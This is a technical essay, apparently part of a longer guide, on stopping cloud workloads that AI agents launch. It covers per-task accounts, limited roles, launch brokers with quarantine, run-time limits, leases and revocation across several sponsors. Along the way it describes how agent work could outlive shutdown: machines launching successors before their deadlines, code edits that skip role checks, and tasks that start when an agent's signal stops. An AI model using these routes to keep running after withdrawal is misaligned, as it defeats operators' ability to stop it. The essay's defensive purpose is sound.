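The simplest arrangement is to give the agent its own AWS account, Google Cloud project or Kubernetes namespace, and to empty it when the task ends. Every workload there belongs to the agent, so the operator doesn't have to work out which ones to delete.

AWS offers a ready-made system for this, Innovation Sandbox on AWS, though AWS designed it for people experimenting with its services rather than for agents. Users lease accounts, and AWS's *Concepts and definitions* defines a lease as a temporary allocation of an account for a specified budget or duration. During clean-up, AWS uses a program called AWS Nuke to delete everything the user created, then checks that the account is clean before returning it to the pool. A similar tool, Disposable Cloud Environment (DCE), destroys all the resources in an account when the time or budget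 runs out, according to DCE's *Concepts*. The University of East London manages more than 330 accounts with the AWS system, so many companies could realistically give each agent task its own account.

In the example, a clean-up begun at 14:20 would have deleted the virtual machine and the function. If it had still been running at 14:40 and covered every Region, it could also have deleted the second machine. Deleting the agent's namespace would have removed the Deployment and its pods. If the CI workflow had been in a separate repository, deleting that repository would have removed the workflow. The cron job would have kept running, because it was on a server that other teams share.

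An operator has to choose carefully between freezing an account and cleaning it up. AWS's *manager guide* describes budget and time thresholds that administrators can set to trigger an alert or a freeze. According to AWS's *Account lifecycle*, a freeze revokes the user's access so that administrators can review the account. The operator did much the same at 14:20, and all five workloads kept running. AWS also says that freezing prevents additional spending, so it's worth testing what a freeze does to a machine that is already running. A clean-up ends the work but also deletes the evidence, so the operator should copy any important disks first. If the deletion fails, the system moves the account to quarantine, and an administrator has to repair it by hand.

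Most tasks also need something from outside their own account. If the archive the agent is converting is in the company's main account, someone has to let a role from the task's account read it. Emptying the task's account removes the workloads but doesn't undo anything they did through that role.

### A short list of weak identities

An operator can limit the agent's `iam:PassRole` permission to two or three named roles, such as one that can write logs and one that can read the task's input files. On Google Cloud, the equivalent is to grant the agent the Service Account User role on individual service accounts. Granting it on the whole project would let the agent attach any service account in the project.

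With such a list, the agent could not have given its machine a role that can launch other machines, and AWS would have refused the launch at 14:40. The original five workloads would have kept running. But if the company had used those weak roles only for agents' work, the operator could have denied the roles all permissions at once, without first checking whether the payment system needed them.

The limit fails if the agent can create roles, edit the permissions of existing ones, or change the code of other teams' functions. AWS checks `iam:PassRole` when a request attaches a role, so a request that changes only a function's code doesn't trigger the check, and the new code runs under the function's existing role.

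Kubernetes has no separate permission for attaching a service account to a pod, so the operator has to keep powerful service accounts out of the agent's namespace. Even that may not be enough, because users who can run privileged pods can use them to gain access to the underlying machine, according to the Kubernetes documentation. An admission rule should therefore block privileged pods in any namespace where an agent can launch work.

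### Tags that the platform requires at launch

An administrator can write an AWS policy that denies launch requests without a particular tag, such as `agent-run`. The policy can also require the tag's value to match a tag on the role making the request, so that one agent can't label its work as another's. The administrator can also require a source identity for sessions the agent starts itself.

If the company had applied the rule to the whole organization, the rule would have covered the machine's role as well as the agent's. The second machine would have needed the tag too, and the operator could have found both machines with one search per Region. The source identity would not have helped with the second machine, because a machine's credentials don't carry it.

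Tags make workloads easier to find but don't stop them. Some resource types don't accept a tag in the request that creates them, and anyone with the right permission can remove a tag later, so the policy should also deny tag removal. In Kubernetes, a label on a Deployment doesn't automatically appear on its pods. A crontab line can have a comment, but nothing forces the agent to write one.

### A broker that launches for the agent

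A broker is a program that launches work on behalf of an agent that has no launch permission of its own. The agent sends a request to the broker, which checks it, records it in a register, and then calls the platform with an approved role, tag and time limit. The broker should write the register entry before the call, because otherwise a crash between the two steps would leave an unrecorded workload running.

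At 14:20, the operator could have told the broker to end everything launched for that agent. The broker has its own credentials, so it could have gone through the register and deleted the workloads within minutes, even after the operator had revoked the agent's credentials.

The register is complete only if nothing can launch work without the broker. The machines the broker starts must have roles that can't launch anything, and software on those machines must send its launch requests to the broker. CI workflows and cron jobs are harder to cover because the agent creates them by writing a file. The company can require a second person to approve changes to workflow files, and it can keep the agent off shared servers.

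A broker can launch and delete work for every agent in the company, so a fault in it or a stolen broker credential could affect all of them.

### Quarantine before first use

A broker that checks only the request may receive a resource that differs from the one it approved. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026) gives the example of a task that is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated machine with read-only access. The payment, the amount and the delivery receipt are all correct, but the resource comes with an administrator credential and can affect outside networks.

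Their design keeps every new resource in quarantine until the broker knows what it can do:

1. The broker records the request and sends it to the provider.
2. Whatever the provider returns goes into storage that the agent can't reach.
3. The broker reads the resource's real permissions from the provider, including its role, its network access and whether it can create further resources.
4. It compares those permissions with the task's limits, counting everything the task already has.
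5. If the resource fits, the agent receives a reference that works only through the broker, never the credential itself.
6. The broker checks again each time the agent uses the resource.

If the broker can't determine one of the permissions, it assumes the widest value consistent with the evidence. If the evidence doesn't limit the value, the resource stays in quarantine.

The fourth step matters because two resources that are acceptable separately can be unacceptable together. A company might let a task read sensitive data or publish to the internet, but not both. A spending limit would miss an agent that signed up for four free workers under different names when its task allowed one. A refund doesn't remove the resource, so the broker keeps counting it until someone has verifiably destroyed it or permanently blocked its use.

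Zhu and Wang's broker also handles retries, such as the repeated deployments that the operator blamed for the DN42 bill. It gives each intended acquisition a fixed key that every retry must reuse, so a retry can't produce a second usable resource. If a request times out, the broker treats the outcome as unknown and quarantines any resource that arrives late.

Zhu and Wang tested the rules on 60 simulated sequences of events, covering paid services, API quotas, computing environments, credentials and new agents. The system accepted all 20 benign sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. A separately written checker agreed on every case. In the simulation, the decisions for a whole sequence took a median of about two milliseconds, excluding network and provider delays.

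They then connected parts of two real coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, to a broker that controlled containers on a local machine. The researchers set the requests in advance, and no language model was involved. Both benign cases ran to completion, and none of the 16 unsafe cases produced an unauthorized request to start a container.

| Where the broker stopped the unsafe case | Cases | What was wrong |
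|---|---|---|
| Before creating a container | 6 | An unregistered tool, missing context or an altered record of the request |
| After creating it but before starting it | 8 | A missing permit, a changed action, an outdated authorization or a changed configuration |
| After one authorized start | 2 | An attempt to use the same start certificate again |

These results depend on every launch passing through the broker. Zhu and Wang exclude general shell commands, direct network access and direct connections to the container software. Many coding agents have a shell, and one that also has a cloud key could launch a machine without going through the broker. The tests are good evidence that the broker's rules work, but a company would have to block those other routes itself.

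Quarantine is also easier with local containers than on EC2, because the broker can create a container without starting it. An ordinary EC2 launch starts the machine immediately, so the broker would probably have to launch it without a role, on a closed network, then inspect it and attach the role afterward. In the example, the inspection would have shown that the requested role could launch other machines, and the broker could have refused to attach it.

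### Maximum run times

A time limit ends a workload even if everyone has forgotten it, but only some workloads have one.

| Workload | Time limit available | What can continue anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud virtual machine | `maxRunDuration` or `terminationTime` | A stopped machine keeps its persistent disks, and someone may be able to restart it |
| EC2 virtual machine | None in an ordinary launch request | The machine |
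| Lambda function | A timeout for each run, and an end date if EventBridge Scheduler starts it | The function, and any trigger without an end date |
| Kubernetes Job | `activeDeadlineSeconds` | A CronJob that creates more Jobs |
| Kubernetes Deployment | None | The Deployment and its pods |
| GitHub workflow | `timeout-minutes` for each job | The schedule |
| Cron job | None in the table, though the `timeout` command can limit a run | The line in the table |

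The maximum instance lifetime setting in EC2 Auto Scaling makes the group replace its older machines with new ones, so it doesn't limit how long the group runs. Cron's standard format has no field for the year, so a line meant to run once on December 5 will run every year on that date.

According to Google Cloud's *Limit the run time of a VM*, a VM's run time can be limited to between 30 seconds and 120 days, and the platform stops or deletes the machine within 30 seconds after the limit is reached. With `maxRunDuration`, a machine that stops and restarts gets the full duration again. With `terminationTime`, the deadline stays fixed after a restart, and once it has passed, the machine can't start until someone changes or removes the deadline. For an agent's work, a fixed deadline with deletion is safer.

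If the agent's machine had been on Google Cloud with a two-hour limit, it would have ended at 16:05 with no action from the operator. The second machine, with the same limit, would have ended at 16:40. But a machine that can launch others could start a successor shortly before its own deadline, and each successor could do the same, so the chain could continue indefinitely without any machine exceeding its limit. To prevent this, the broker should give each descendant a deadline no later than its launcher's.

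On AWS, the broker can set up a separate schedule that terminates the machine at its deadline. That's safer than a timer inside the machine, which software running there could cancel.

### Leases that depend on the agent's approval

A fixed limit requires someone to guess how long the job will take. A lease on a workload is a short limit that a service keeps extending while the work still has approval. Google Cloud's setting is hard to use as a lease because the operator has to stop the machine to change it. The broker would therefore have to track the leases and terminate any workload whose lease runs out.

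Lease renewal must depend on something the operator can withdraw. If a workload could renew its lease using only its own identity, the lease would last as long as the workload did, just as its tokens do now. The launching credential is also a poor basis, because it expires at 15:00 even when nothing is wrong. A better basis is the agent's registration or the approval for its task, which can remain valid after a token expires.

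South recommends removing an agent's identity when the agent is decommissioned or suspected of being compromised, and sending that change to every connected system. Revoking the agent's current credentials is not enough. A lease service could be one of those connected systems. The six-hour archive conversion would then continue past 15:00 if the credential merely expired, but would end soon after 14:20 if the operator withdrew the agent's approval.

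The lease length determines how long the work can continue after a withdrawal. This table assumes the machine started at 14:05, the service refuses all renewals from 14:20, and the broker does nothing else.

| Lease length | Renewal interval | Last successful renewal | Machine ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 14:15 | 14:30 |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 14:15 | 14:45 |
| 2 hours | 30 minutes | None | 16:05 |

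Only the shortest lease would have stopped the first machine before it launched the second at 14:40. With the longer leases, the broker would also have to refuse new launches as soon as the operator withdrew approval.

### Long jobs and failed renewals

Time limits can kill useful work. In the forum post *Google Batch job VMs are terminated after 7d*, a user describes long jobs that failed after seven days, although the user had set no limit and understood the documentation to allow 14. The log shows that the machine had passed its termination time and that its group then began to recreate it, so the user lost the job and still had a machine to pay for. Google Cloud's *Limit the run time of VMs in a MIG* confirms that a managed instance group, the equivalent of an Auto Scaling group, deletes machines that reach their limit. An operator who wants the work to end has to deal with the group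 as well as the machine.

Much of this objection doesn't apply to renewable leases, because a job can run for weeks as long as its approval is renewed. Saving progress also limits how much work an unwanted stop can destroy. If the archive conversion saves its work every 20 minutes, it loses at most 20 minutes of computing plus the time to restart. For jobs that can't save their progress, a person should probably approve a longer fixed limit at the start.

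It's harder to answer the objection that a failed renewal service would stop everything that depends on it. An AWS outage in October 2025 shows how expiry can go wrong. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, EC2 keeps an internal lease on each physical server and checks the server every few minutes. Those checks depended on DynamoDB, a database service. When it failed at 23:48 on October 19, the leases slowly began to expire.

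Machines that were already running stayed healthy. But until a server had a new lease, EC2 couldn't launch new machines on it or process state changes, such as shutdowns, for the machines already there. When the database came back at 02:25, so many servers needed new leases that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and the retries added to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. They had restored all the leases by 05:28, but EC2 didn't fully recover until 13:50.

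When machines in Redshift, AWS's data warehouse service, couldn't refresh their credentials, the service's automation tried to replace them. New launches were failing, so the replacements couldn't start, and some customers' clusters remained unavailable long after the database had recovered. AWS finished restoring them at 04:05 on October 21, more than a day after the outage began.

A lease service for agents should therefore distinguish a refused renewal from no answer. A refusal means someone has withdrawn approval, so the work should stop when the lease ends. If the service doesn't answer, the broker could block new launches but let existing work continue for a set grace period. A four-hour grace period would have covered the 2 hours 37 minutes of the database failure, but not the 5 hours 40 minutes before all the server leases were back. Renewals should also be staggered so that they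 don't all arrive together after an outage.

If the operator withdraws approval while the service is unreachable, the work can continue until the grace period ends, much as the cut-off gateways kept accepting calls in the experiment by Liu, Yu and Zhang. The operator can still terminate the workload directly or deny its role. The company can also limit the damage from a failed service by using leases only for agents' work, so that the failure doesn't affect the payment system.

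### A workload with two sponsors

Sometimes a second team has a legitimate reason to keep the agent's workload running. If the finance team needs the converted archive and has separately approved the conversion, withdrawing the agent's authority should stop the agent's test machine but not the conversion. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that delegation among agents can branch and merge, so a simple family tree may not describe it.

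Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, published in August, define what should stop when someone withdraws a single delegation. Let $G$ be the network of delegations and $e$ the withdrawn one. Let $\text{reach}(G)$ be everything connected to a trusted starting point by at least one unbroken chain of delegations. The set that loses its authority is

$$T(e) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

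A workload stops only if every chain that authorized it used the withdrawn delegation. The conversion still has a chain through the finance team, so it continues, along with anything it launched. The test machine's only chain went through the agent, so it stops.

If the agent's and the finance team's approvals end at the same time, the system has to evaluate both withdrawals together. If it evaluates them separately, it finds each time that the conversion still has another sponsor, so it stops nothing. Liu and colleagues tested separate evaluation on random networks. In about 21% of the sets of withdrawals they sampled, it missed at least one agent that should have lost its authority.

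They also recorded workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for combining agents, and replayed them with different revocation rules. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another sponsor, VERA preserved the agent, while a rule that stops everything below the withdrawn delegation revoked it. A rule that uses only one organization's records missed agents it should have revoked in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed into another organization.

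The 320-to-0 result follows almost directly from the two rules, and many of the cases repeat the same workflows. A more informative result is that 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input included an agent with more than one sponsor. But the researchers chose those workflows, so even that figure doesn't show how common shared agents are in companies.

VERA covers only the policy that any one sponsor is enough to keep work running. If the conversion needs approval from both the records team and the finance team, losing either should stop it, and that requires a different calculation. VERA also doesn't cover getting the revocation to every system. Its networks consist of agents rather than virtual machines, so a company using it for workloads would need a register of each workload's sponsors.

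A workload can still be unsafe when it has a second sponsor. If the operator withdrew the agent's approval because its code was deleting files, the finance team's approval doesn't justify continuing to run that code. The operator should pause the conversion and ask the finance team whether it wants to restart with a version that someone has checked.

### Work that starts when a signal stops

Stopping an agent can also start new work. In a November 2026 article proposing a coordinated shutdown for AI evaluations, Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Backup systems are commonly built this way, with a standby machine that takes over when the main one stops signaling.

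Suppose that in the 14:00 example the agent had used its launching credential to update a file every minute, and a separate function launched a replacement machine whenever the updates stopped. Revoking the credential at 14:20 would have stopped the updates, and a new machine would have started a minute or two later. With a lease, by contrast, the workload ends when the signal stops.

Lu proposes disabling the waiting task before stopping the agent. If a service has to keep operating, a trusted replacement should take over first. The shutdown also covers saved instructions and configuration changes that could restart the work. An independent verifier then checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. Before anyone restarts the agent, people review any saved state it will reuse. Lu reports no test of this design.

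The operator has to know about the waiting task, which is another reason to keep a complete register. Without one, the operator can apply the launch freeze before revoking the credential. The freeze would have blocked the replacement machine in the example, but it would not have stopped a program already running that responded to the lost signal by deleting files.

### Which measures to adopt first

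A separate account and a short list of weak roles are the best place for most companies to start, because both use settings the platforms already have. Together they would have prevented the launch at 14:40 and let the operator delete the first machine and the function without tracing anything. Required tags and fixed deadlines add little work after that.

A broker with leases takes much more effort, since the company has to build it, keep it running and block every way of launching work without it. It probably makes sense only for a company whose agents launch work many times a day. A company with one agent and a few machines could get much of the benefit from fixed deadlines and a person who checks the account each evening.

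Account boundaries, attach permissions and brokers don't cover the cron job, which sits on a server where the agent can log in. The company can instead remove that login and have the agent schedule its work inside the agent's own account or namespace, where the operator can delete the schedule along with everything else.
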